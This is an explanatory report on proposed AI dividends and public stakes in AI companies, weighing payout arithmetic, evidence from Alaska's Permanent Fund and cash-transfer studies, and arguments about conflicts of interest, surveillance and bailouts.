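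According to its filing, Anthropic sold $17 billion of services in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. A 5% share of the third quarter's revenue would have raised about $850 million, or $2.48 per person, and increased the loss to about $1.4 billion.

*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that the filing shows a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. This figure is less useful because most of the loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a higher cost for them as the company became more valuable.

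A more favorable measure of profit leaves out stock paid to employees and the cost of matching their charitable donations. By that measure, Anthropic kept 15 cents of every dollar of sales in the third quarter. A 10% revenue share would have taken two thirds of that profit.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic profitable and cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. A 5% levy on annualised sales of $80 billion would cost $4 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay from its savings for a long time. But Nolan reports that the company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is more than thirteen years of sales at the third quarter's rate, and the savings are meant to help pay for it.

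### A share of ownership

According to Erickson and colleagues, OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A 5% stake at that valuation would be worth $50 billion. If the government could sell all the shares without pushing down the price, each person would get a single payment of $146. If it kept the shares in a fund that paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get $7.31 a year.

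At the $852 billion valuation behind OpenAI's reported offer, each person's one-time share would be $125. The Algorithm's *Your family’s $300 stake in OpenAI* (2026) divides the offered stake among 133 million households instead and gets about $320 per household.

Two more offers followed in October 2026, and neither would go through the government's budget. On 18 October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund and said it would give the fund 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Press reports valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for its stock offering, so Diamandis estimates the gift would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion. Divided equally, that is $219 to $292 a person, or $11 to $15 a year if the fund instead paid out 5% of its value annually.

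But Anthropic has not promised to divide the fund equally or to send anyone a cheque. According to *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026), the fund will be a company that Anthropic owns. Unlike American private foundations, a fund of this type does not have to pay out 5% a year. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Musk promised one SpaceX share to every American child in 2027. The share's latest closing price was $146, the same amount each person would get from 5% of a trillion-dollar company. At that price, giving shares to 72 million children would cost about $10.5 billion. Trump said the shares would go through Trump Accounts. The law otherwise limits children's accounts to index funds, but temporary Treasury regulations cover gifts of stock. Cellini says that under these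 regulations a family can't refuse such a gift and generally has to keep the shares for five years, though for older children the restriction ends sooner, at the close of the calendar year in which they turn 17. By 26 October Musk had not said which children would qualify.

On 21 October Trump again called for local payments, writing that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the host community "and/or individuals within the community". He gave no amount, so it is impossible to calculate what each resident would receive.

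### Where Sanders's $1,000 comes from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. If that estimate is right, 5% of the fund would be $350 billion, or $1,023 a person.

The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were valued at about $1.8 trillion combined, so about $12.2 trillion would have to come from elsewhere.

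Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about $7.7 trillion. Nvidia adds about $5 trillion, the value used in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). The payment grows with the list:

| Companies in the fund | Total value | Yearly payment per person |
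|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.8 trillion | $133 |
| The same, plus Alphabet and Meta | $7.7 trillion | $563 |
| The same, plus Nvidia | $12.7 trillion | $928 |
| Sanders's estimate | $14 trillion | $1,023 |

This leaves only $1.3 trillion for all other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which Axios expects the bill to cover. The $14 trillion would be too low if the bill counted whole companies, but it covers only the AI part of each one. Thomson Reuters reports that the separated businesses could not own each other's shares or have directors in common. Investors would then have to decide how to divide Google's value between its search advertising and its AI models. If half of Alphabet's and Meta's value went to their AI businesses, the $563 in the table would fall to about $348.

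People might not receive the whole amount in cash, either, because social spending would come out of the same 5%, according to the bill's summary, which TaxProf Blog reproduces. Every $100 billion that Congress spent on health care or housing would reduce each cheque by $292.

It is also unclear where the fund would get $350 billion a year in cash. Axios reports that the bill prohibits the fund from selling its shares, so the money would have to come from the dividends that companies pay to their shareholders. Because private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion.

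AI companies are unlikely to pay shareholders much while they are investing so heavily. The Congressional Research Service puts AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion in 2026. Even Alphabet, one of the most profitable companies in the world, was raising money from investors by selling new shares, and Reuters reported in June that it had increased the sale to $84.75 billion.

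The payout would also depend on the share price. Sanders told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that the public would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst. But if the shares lost half their value, a 5% payout would drop from $1,023 to about $512, perhaps during a recession. Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, thinks a bubble is likely. He notes that Nvidia's market value peaked at roughly 20% of the country's yearly output, while Microsoft's peaked at less than 6% in the technology bubble of the late 1990s.

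The amount also depends on whether children count. If only adults received the $350 billion, each would get about $1,297. A single adult without children would get $274 more than if children were included, while a couple with two children would get $2,594 instead of $4,093.

### What economists and budget analysts expect

Published estimates mostly agree with these sums. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic each give up 3% of their shares. After a decade of growth, the fund would hold about $140 billion, and paying out 4% of that each year would give each American roughly $20 a year. Without the decade of growth, the same method gives about $6. Even if the companies' combined value rose ten- or twentyfold, the magazine expects annual payments of only a few hundred dollars each.

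The Economist also considers charging AI developers, chipmakers and cloud providers 0.2% of their market value every year. It estimates that this would raise about $40 billion, which works out at $117 a person. At that rate, the companies must together be worth about $20 trillion, which helps to explain Sanders's $14 trillion, a figure that looks large next to OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

Ordinary taxes might raise more than most of these schemes. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that models federal policy, projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to yearly federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is $632 a person, eighteen times what a 10% share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current revenue would raise. The gain would be about twice as large if AI did not also shift income from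 wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly.

Nobody has proposed sending out that $216 billion as cheques, and the government has other uses for it. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe a study of several AI scenarios. Federal debt keeps rising relative to the economy in all of them, and Gordon and Patel doubt that a special tax on AI would raise enough to change this.

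None of these sums comes close to replacing a wage. Diamandis calculates that giving every adult $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion, more than twenty times the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who would bear the cost

A company that owes a share of its revenue can try to recover the money by charging customers more. Gordon and Patel make this point about a token tax, which falls on everyone who uses AI and can also raise the prices of other products that businesses use AI to make.

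Suppose a developer charges $20 a month for a chatbot and owes 5% of its sales. To keep $20 after paying that share, it has to charge $21.05, which costs the subscriber an extra $12.63 a year. If the dividend is $17.54, someone with one subscription gains about $5. A freelance programmer who pays $200 a month loses about $109, and someone who never uses AI keeps the full $17.54, less whatever other businesses add to their prices.

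Competition may prevent the price rise. Anthropic was already cutting prices in the third quarter, and Baker argues that most users could manage with cheap Chinese models. If the levy did not apply to those models, American developers that raised their prices would lose customers to them. Shareholders would then bear most of the cost, and the revenue that funds the dividend might shrink.

A tax paid in shares does not raise prices, at least at first, because the company spends no cash. LPE Project argues that shareholders would bear most of the tax and that they are the people best able to pay. But Axios points out that the shareholders include pension funds and ordinary retirement accounts. Eight large technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

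A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $40,000 in those eight companies. If the government took half of all eight outright, she would lose about $20,000, roughly what Sanders's dividend would pay her over twenty years. The bill would cost her much less if it covered only the AI parts of the companies. By Bessent's count, 38% of families own no shares, and they would lose nothing from their savings.

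## What have existing public dividends done?

In October 2026 Alaska began paying $1,200 each to nearly 600,000 residents, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a state announcement. That is slightly more than every American would receive under Sanders's bill. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has invested the state's oil money for almost fifty years.

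### How oil becomes a yearly payment

Alaska's legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million when North Slope oil first made the state rich in the 1970s, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to put part of the state's future oil income into a permanent fund.

Companies that pump oil from state land owe Alaska a royalty, a share of what the oil is worth, much like the revenue share in the September reports. The state constitution sends at least 25% of royalties to the fund, and a statute raises this to 50% for leases issued after 1979, according to *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* by the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), the state agency that invests the money.

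Alaska's Permanent Fund received its first deposit, $734,000, in February 1977, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion. Royalties now matter much less than investment returns. APFC (2026) reported that royalties added $535 million in the year to June, while the state withdrew $3.8 billion.

The legislature can't spend the principal, the part of the fund that holds the royalties. It can spend the investment income, but a 2018 law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value, as the Alaska Office of Management & Budget (2025) explains. The average covers the five years before the most recent one, so a market crash doesn't immediately shrink the state budget. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the withdrawal about $4 billion.

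Alaska can afford its dividend because it has a lot of oil and few people. Its fund holds about $124,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. A national fund with as much per person would need about $42 trillion, three times the $14 trillion that AI companies would have to be worth for Sanders's estimate to hold.

Saving for decades would help, but perhaps less than the comparison with Alaska suggests. Suppose the government put 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current revenue, about $6 billion a year, into a fund that earned 5% a year after inflation. After fifty years without payouts, the fund would hold about $1.26 trillion. It could then pay each resident about $184 a year, assuming today's population of 342 million. The companies' sales will probably grow, which would raise the figure, but payments that began in 2076 would come too late to help someone through losing a job to AI in 2027.

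Alaska could also get the money more easily because it owned the oil. A company that refused to pay the royalty couldn't drill. The federal government doesn't own the AI models, even if the public wrote much of the text they were trained on, so it would have to raise the money through a tax or a gift.

### The fight over the earnings

The 1976 amendment doesn't mention a dividend. The legislature created one by statute and first paid it in 1982, when every eligible resident got $1,000. For later payments, the statute divided half of the fund's average yearly income over five years among eligible residents, including children. Politicians followed this formula for more than three decades, reports the Alaska Watchman (2026), a conservative news site. Even under the formula, payments ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend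 Applications & Payments*.

In 2016, with the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend budget, cutting each resident's payment from $2,052 to $1,022. One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed a law to reserve fund income for dividends without a yearly vote, according to Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska*. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled against them, holding that the legislature has to approve dividends in the ordinary budget, where the governor can veto them. The dividend formula is still law, but it no longer determines the size of the payment.

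| Year | Dividend per person | State election year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,606 | No |
| 2020 | $992 | Yes |
| 2021 | $1,114 | No |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Yes |

The last two amounts come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). According to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), the 2025 payment was the smallest ever after inflation. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that legislators had been approving larger dividends in election years. 2020 doesn't fit this pattern well, but every election-year payment since then has been larger than the previous year's. Oil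 prices and budget surpluses also affected the amounts, so vote-seeking is only a partial explanation.

The dividend is now far below the amount set by the formula. Under the formula, it would have been about $3,900 in 2026, according to Keithley's *The Friday column* (2026). Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed $3,700. The legislature cut this to $1,200 and saved $1.5 billion, according to Alaska Landmine's *The Sunday Minefield* (2026).

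Most of the money withdrawn from the fund now pays for public services. In the budget year that ended in June 2026, dividends accounted for $685 million of the $3.8 billion withdrawn, or about 18%. The whole withdrawal supplied about two thirds of the state's unrestricted general revenue.

Two state legislators argued about this at an Anchorage forum in April 2026, which Johnston (2026) summarises in *Fiscal Policy*. Carolyn Hall wanted to pause the dividend until the state could afford it. She contrasted the $685 million with the $180 million the state had budgeted for construction and maintenance, when it had $2.4 billion of overdue repairs. Will Stapp, the only speaker who wanted to keep the dividend as a structural part of the state's finances, replied that it works as a spending cap, because legislators who want to spend more have to take the money from their constituents' cheques, which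 the constituents notice.

Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, cites the economist Matthew Berman's description of the cuts as "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Losing $2,700 costs someone who earns $20,000 a year 13.5% of their income, and someone who earns $200,000 1.35%. But the comparison also depends on what the state does with the money. For example, a poor family gets some of it back if the money keeps their children's school open.

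Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming also have large resource funds but don't pay residents dividends. Angela Rodell, a former head of APFC, told the forum that Alaska's arrangement had become a political liability. Wyoming uses its fund for general services and has no annual fight over dividends. This supports her view, though residents of those states also have no dividend to lose.

Sanders's bill could recreate Alaska's problem nationally, because dividends and social programmes would draw on the same 5% of the fund. Congress could protect the dividend with a permanent appropriation, which pays out without a yearly vote, but a later Congress could repeal it.

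Alaskans still disagree about the dividend's future. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending it with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). At $1,200 a year, a resident would take a little over eight years to collect that much. In November, voters elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat (Stone, 2026, *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor*). He plans to seek a constitutional amendment on the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, wants the amendment to guarantee the dividend too.

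### Did Alaskans stop working?

Almost all Alaskans get the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu couldn't measure its effects by comparing Alaskans who get it with those who don't. Instead, they built a "synthetic" Alaska from a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights to match Alaska's employment, age, sex, education and industries as closely as possible before the dividend began. The synthetic Alaska for employment was made up of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

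In both the real and the synthetic Alaska, 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had jobs from 1977 to 1981. From 1982 to 2014, the employment rate in the real Alaska was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic one, which is effectively no difference. If the dividend had discouraged people from working, the real Alaska's rate should have been lower.

Jones and Marinescu tested whether this could be luck by repeating the comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years. About 94% of these imaginary dividends were followed by a bigger gap in employment than the real one. The 95% confidence interval for the real dividend's effect runs from a fall of 3.0 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so the study rules out a collapse in employment but not a moderate loss of jobs.

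Part-time work did increase, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Only 2% of the imaginary dividends produced a gap that large. Married women seem to account for much of the increase. Some people probably cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working. The study can't separate the two.

Jones and Marinescu's preferred explanation for finding no drop in employment is that Alaskans spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs. Earlier research on lottery winners implies that the dividend should lower the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points because people need their wages less. Research on local spending implies that it should add back about 1.0 point. Together, these estimates predict a net loss of 0.7 points, which is within the study's margin of error.

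A national AI dividend might not produce the same boost. Alaska's fund invests all over the world, so the dividend brings outside money into a small economy. A levy on American AI companies would mostly move money between Americans.

The size of the payment also matters. Jones and Marinescu put the average Alaskan family's payment at about $3,900 a year, whereas a family of four would get about $70 from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Hardly anyone would quit a job over $70, so Alaska's result is more relevant to a dividend on the scale of Sanders's.

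### Poverty

A payment of a thousand dollars or more noticeably helps poor households. Hall, who wanted to pause the dividend, nevertheless told the Anchorage forum that research had found it reduces poverty in Alaska by roughly 20%. Berman's *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018) estimates a similar effect among rural Indigenous Alaskans, with the dividend lowering their poverty rate from about 28% to about 22%.

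An estimate like this depends on what people would earn without the payment. Someone who lost a $1,500 dividend might work more to make up for it, in which case the dividend lifts fewer people out of poverty than simply subtracting the payment from income would suggest. In remote villages with few jobs, though, people often can't work more.

A small AI dividend probably wouldn't have the same result. An extra $70 would lift a family of four over the poverty line only if the family's income was already within $70 of the line.

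### Casino profits and Cherokee children

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, has shared casino profits with its members since 1996. The payments began while researchers were already following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them American Indian, so the researchers could compare the same families before and after the money arrived.

*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2010) compared Cherokee children with non-Indian children from the surrounding area, whose families got no payments. It also compared younger and older children, because a child who was 9 when the study began spent more years at home with the extra income than one who was 13. If the money helped, the younger Cherokee children should have done better than the older ones, by more than any such difference among the non-Indian children.

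A study by Akee and colleagues found that dividends helped children, especially in poor families. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year raised children's education by about one year at age 21 and reduced their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. Akee and colleagues thought better parenting was a likely reason. As Jones and Marinescu note, the study found no effect on how much parents worked.

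*Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (Costello, Compton and colleagues, 2003) found that when the payments lifted a family out of poverty, the children's behavioural problems fell to about the level of children who had never been poor, but anxiety and depression didn't improve.

These effects are large, but they were measured in only about 350 Cherokee children in one place. The casino also created jobs, and the tribe spent part of its profits on services, so the payments may not explain all of the effects. Comparing younger with older children removes some of this problem, but better services could also have helped the youngest most.

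The Cherokee payments averaged about $4,000 a year per adult, or around $8,000 for a couple. Sanders's dividend would give a couple with two children about half of that. The public would own part of the business that funds the dividend, much as the tribe owns the casino that funds its payments. But the casino is profitable and the tribe decides how to divide the profits, while half of OpenAI would currently bring no profit to divide.

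### A thousand dollars a month

The best evidence on larger payments comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman backed. The trial gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. OpenAI, through OpenResearch, supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants, including federal ones, paid for the design and analysis.

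The participants were 21 to 40 years old and mostly poor. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the money raised a typical household's income by about 40%. A lottery determined who got the larger payment, so later differences between the groups should come from the money. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, rates the study's design "High".

People who got $1,000 a month worked somewhat less, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Compared with the control group:

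- Their income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower.
- The share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower.
- They worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about the same.

Counting everyone in the household, each extra dollar reduced other income by about 28 cents. The family was still 72 cents better off.

Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that the cash helped people train, start a business or hold out for a better job, as supporters of basic income often hope it will. People mainly used the extra time for leisure. The quality of their jobs didn't improve, and the payments had no significant effect on degrees or new businesses, though younger participants may have studied a little more. Participants reported feeling better in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared.

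OpenAI's funding is a reason to read the study carefully, since Altman had often argued that AI might make a basic income necessary. But the results do little to promote basic income. If the funder had influenced them, they would probably show more new businesses and happier participants.

The trial's results have little bearing on a dividend of $17.54 a year. They are more relevant to the universal basic income that Amodei describes. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, and the taxes needed to raise that much would also affect how people worked. The trial didn't test that effect because participants paid nothing towards the scheme.

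It also took place while wages for low-paid workers were rising fast. If AI had eliminated many of the jobs participants could do, working two hours less would matter less to the economy, because there would be more workers than jobs.

### Would a dividend make AI popular?

Trump predicted that "giving back" would make AI very popular. Alaska is the natural place to check, since its residents have received money from oil for more than forty years. They like the dividend, though that doesn't necessarily mean they like the oil industry. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, while 20% said it had made none.

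Stapp told the Anchorage forum that most Alaskans see the dividend as their personal share of the state's minerals. He thinks it keeps voters connected to the resource industry, and that without it they would no longer see how much the state depends on oil. This is a politician's impression, though he has reason to know what his constituents think. After he voted for a $1,500 dividend, he said, constituents who considered it too small sent him messages, some of them violent in tone.

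In November 2020, Alaskans sided with oil companies when they voted about 58% to 42% against a ballot measure to raise taxes on the state's largest oil fields. The dividend might have contributed, but so might the state's many oil jobs or the companies' expensive campaign against the measure. To isolate the dividend's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar people who received different amounts, or ask the same people about oil before and after the payments began.

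The size of Alaska's dividend also depends less on new oil production than on the legislature, which now decides the payment. Oil revenue fell from 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016.

An AI revenue share would tie people's money to the industry more closely, because the payment would rise and fall with the companies' sales. That could give voters a reason to oppose rules that slow those sales. A payment of $17.54 a year would be a weak reason, particularly for someone whose electricity bill had gone up by more than that. A larger dividend might create more goodwill, but Stapp's messages suggest that people could react badly when it shrank.

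## What are the arguments for and against?

Many Alaskans see their dividend as a share of minerals that belong to them. Supporters of an AI dividend similarly argue that the public supplied the material companies used to build AI. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that companies fed their models material including books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He quotes Altman's description of this material as humanity's "collective experience" and "knowledge".

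Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) replies that by this logic highway contractors would owe the government shares because trucks use public roads, and so would drug companies because their researchers went to state universities. These examples show that using something public doesn't automatically make the public an owner. But truckers pay fuel tax and students pay tuition, while a company that copied a novel without permission may have paid its author nothing.

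The argument supports some kind of payment, but it doesn't settle who should get it or how much. A national dividend would give a novelist the same amount as someone who has never published anything. It would give nothing to a novelist in Kenya, though Sanders himself says that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity.

Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, bases his claim on infrastructure instead. He told Reuters, in an article carried by The Financial Express, that public infrastructure is "a citizen domain" that no billionaire can "just grab". In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, he says AI's owners use the internet and the electrical grid for free, and compares them to the few people who held enormous land grants from the British king in 1750. "For free" is an exaggeration, since data centres pay for electricity and internet connections. His argument is stronger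 for the public research behind the internet, which users aren't billed for.

Blasi wants state and national funds to borrow money, buy AI shares and repay the loans from the returns. He says this is not nationalisation, because the funds would be doing what rich investors do. But a fund that borrowed $100 to buy shares would still owe $100 if the shares lost half their value. He also suggests that each state's fund ask AI companies for options on 1% of their equity every year. If all fifty states did that, a company operating nationwide would owe options on half of its equity each year, so the idea needs a common limit.

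### Owners and workers

Another argument for a dividend is that a few owners will collect the gains from AI while workers bear the losses. United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain said in April that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits" and that workers must get their fair share, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general and did not endorse a particular payment.

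In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) doubt that job losses will be so large. They cite research finding that AI can reduce demand for certain tasks but can also make companies more productive and increase their need for workers. They would rather help people adjust and learn to use AI. But even if employment doesn't fall, most of the gains could still go to shareholders, so their argument is a better response to the fear of job losses than to the complaint about inequality.

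A stake would not automatically help the people who lose their jobs either. Fortune (2026) notes that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government and is not earmarked for a specific use, and no current rule would direct AI income to people harmed by AI. Blasi's funds would pay affected retirees and older workers first, exclude the top tenth of earners and require recipients to help non-profits each week. Officials would then have to decide whose job AI had affected, which would be hard if, say, a clerk's employer had merged with a rival and bought AI software in the same year.

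### Nationalisation and surveillance

According to Ma, Sacks wrote that he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses. He decided against it because he thought nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun.

Many conservatives fear that officials might use a central bank digital currency, a form of government-issued electronic money, to monitor spending. Sacks told them to fear a central government AI even more. He said it could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. In his view, the United States could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

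Sacks could lose money from a large tax on AI shares. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, though he had sold others. This financial interest doesn't mean his argument about surveillance is wrong.

A better reply to Sacks is that the government can put heavy pressure on AI companies without owning a stake in them. Huddleston and DeHaven, who also oppose stakes, recall that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands. The government held no shares in Anthropic at the time.

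Ownership would add more to that power in some designs than in others. A 5% stake in non-voting shares gives its owner no right to read the company's customers' chats or change its models. Under Sanders's bill, public representatives would have half the votes. Huddleston and DeHaven fear that officials could use such a position to limit criticism or get data on citizens that they couldn't otherwise obtain. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the same danger in "soft" nationalisation, which it says includes wealth-sharing partnerships. That category seems too broad, because the Treasury would need a company's sales records to collect a revenue share, but not access to its models.

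### Would a government restrict a product it earns from?

Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters in June that a deal like the one with Intel would make the government less attentive to the public interest and more concerned with "ensuring that its investment pays off". Axios made the same point about OpenAI's reported offer, writing that a government owning 5% of the company would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of its models.

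How strong that interest would be depends on the design. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a new model that could help criminals attack power grids, and the government delays its release by six months. The company loses $10 billion of sales and 10% of its market value. In another case, the government lets the company sell the model but requires safety tests that cost $1 billion a year. Sales don't change, but the company's value falls by $20 billion. The public would lose these amounts:

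| What the public has | Loss from the delay | Loss from the testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | $500 million | Nothing |
| 5% of the shares, voting or non-voting | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% of the shares | $50 billion | $10 billion |

The paper losses on shares would be visible within minutes of the announcement, while the lost revenue would show up over the following months. The delay costs about $1.50 per person in the country under the revenue share and $146 under the 50% stake.

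A revenue share gives the government a smaller conflict of interest than an equity stake of the same percentage, and no direct conflict over rules that only raise a company's costs. It still gives the government a reason to resist rules that limit sales, such as one that blocks a dangerous model.

Voting rights don't change the government's financial temptation, but they give it more ways to act on that temptation or resist it. Sanders wants votes so that the public can block harmful decisions, and Latitude Media argues that a passive stake could not give it that power. Directors representing the public might learn about a dangerous model before any regulator did and stop its release. They might also privately approve the release for the sake of the share price. With non-voting shares, the government has the same financial interest but can't interfere through the board, so it has to rely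 on ordinary regulation to stop a release.

The government arguably already has this conflict with every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21% and loses money whenever a rule reduces them. But the conflict depends on how the government pays people as well as on what it owns. Hardly anyone notices a small fall in corporate tax receipts. If millions of people expected an AI dividend each autumn, they could blame a smaller cheque on officials who had delayed a model.

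A government also has a reason for caution that private shareholders lack. If a model helps someone cause a blackout, shareholders lose part of their investment, but the government has to answer to everyone who lost electricity. Chilson's warning is most convincing for risks that are uncertain or years away, because the dividend is due now.

In their June essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point to Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that dependence on those companies has held the government back from acting on climate change. But the fund may not be the only source of that dependence, because Norway also taxes oil profits at 78% and owns most of the oil company Equinor directly. If tax revenue contributed to the dependence, the example weakens their case for taxing AI companies instead of owning them.

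Nvidia's sales to China are a closer test of a revenue share. The government had blocked the sale of certain chips, then allowed it after Nvidia agreed to hand over part of the revenue. This is what one would expect if the money had weakened the restriction. But Trump may have wanted to allow the sales anyway, as a favour to Nvidia or in bargaining with China, and taken the money as a bonus.

If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would also have a reason to be stricter with Anthropic. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes two senators with similar worries. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, does not want the government tied to one company when a better one comes along. Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, says companies bidding for defence contracts already expect to lose to firms in which the Defense Department has a stake.

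Holding equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove most of the government's reason to favour one of them. New companies outside the arrangement would still be at a disadvantage, and the government would have a reason to avoid any rule that slowed the whole industry.

Congress could reduce the conflict by separating the owner from the regulator. Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission would manage the shares, and a different agency could decide which models were safe to release. But the president would nominate the commissioners and choose the heads of most agencies, so a president who cared about the fund's value could pressure both the commission and the agency.

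### Who pays if AI companies fail?

Critics on the left and right suspect that a public stake is a way to get taxpayers to rescue AI companies. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, asked what else OpenAI was supposed to do with $1.4 trillion of obligations and $14 billion of revenue. OpenAI's revenue has since grown a lot, but it is still tiny compared with those obligations.

OpenAI gave its critics some reason for suspicion. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a possible government "backstop" that would make it cheaper to borrow for data centres. She and Altman tried to retract the remark after a public outcry, according to Oligarch Watch's *An AI Trojan Horse*. Altman said that month that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants but had not pursued them for data centres.

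If the companies donate the shares, the risk to taxpayers is political pressure for a bailout. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that ownership would give the government incentives to make sure AI companies never fail. Suppose a public fund holds OpenAI shares worth $50 billion and the company needs $20 billion to survive. Officials would have to either spend $20 billion of taxpayers' money on a rescue or explain to voters why the fund's $50 billion has disappeared.

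But governments also rescue companies in which they hold no shares, as the United States did with banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009. If Washington would probably save a large AI company anyway, taxpayers would be better off having shared in its gains beforehand. This is a good but partial reply to the bailout objection, because owning shares would also make a rescue more likely. A revenue share would create less pressure for a rescue, since the public would lose a yearly payment but no savings.

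Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government wait for the companies to fail, then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. The public would avoid the fall in the share price, but it would take over the cost of running the models when private investors had decided the models weren't worth it.

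### Taxes instead of shares

Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the senator is trying to achieve two goals with one policy. To share the money, they suggest taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. To influence how AI develops, they want governments to build public models that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is open about its training data. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on performance, so few customers seem likely to use it to put pressure on those companies.

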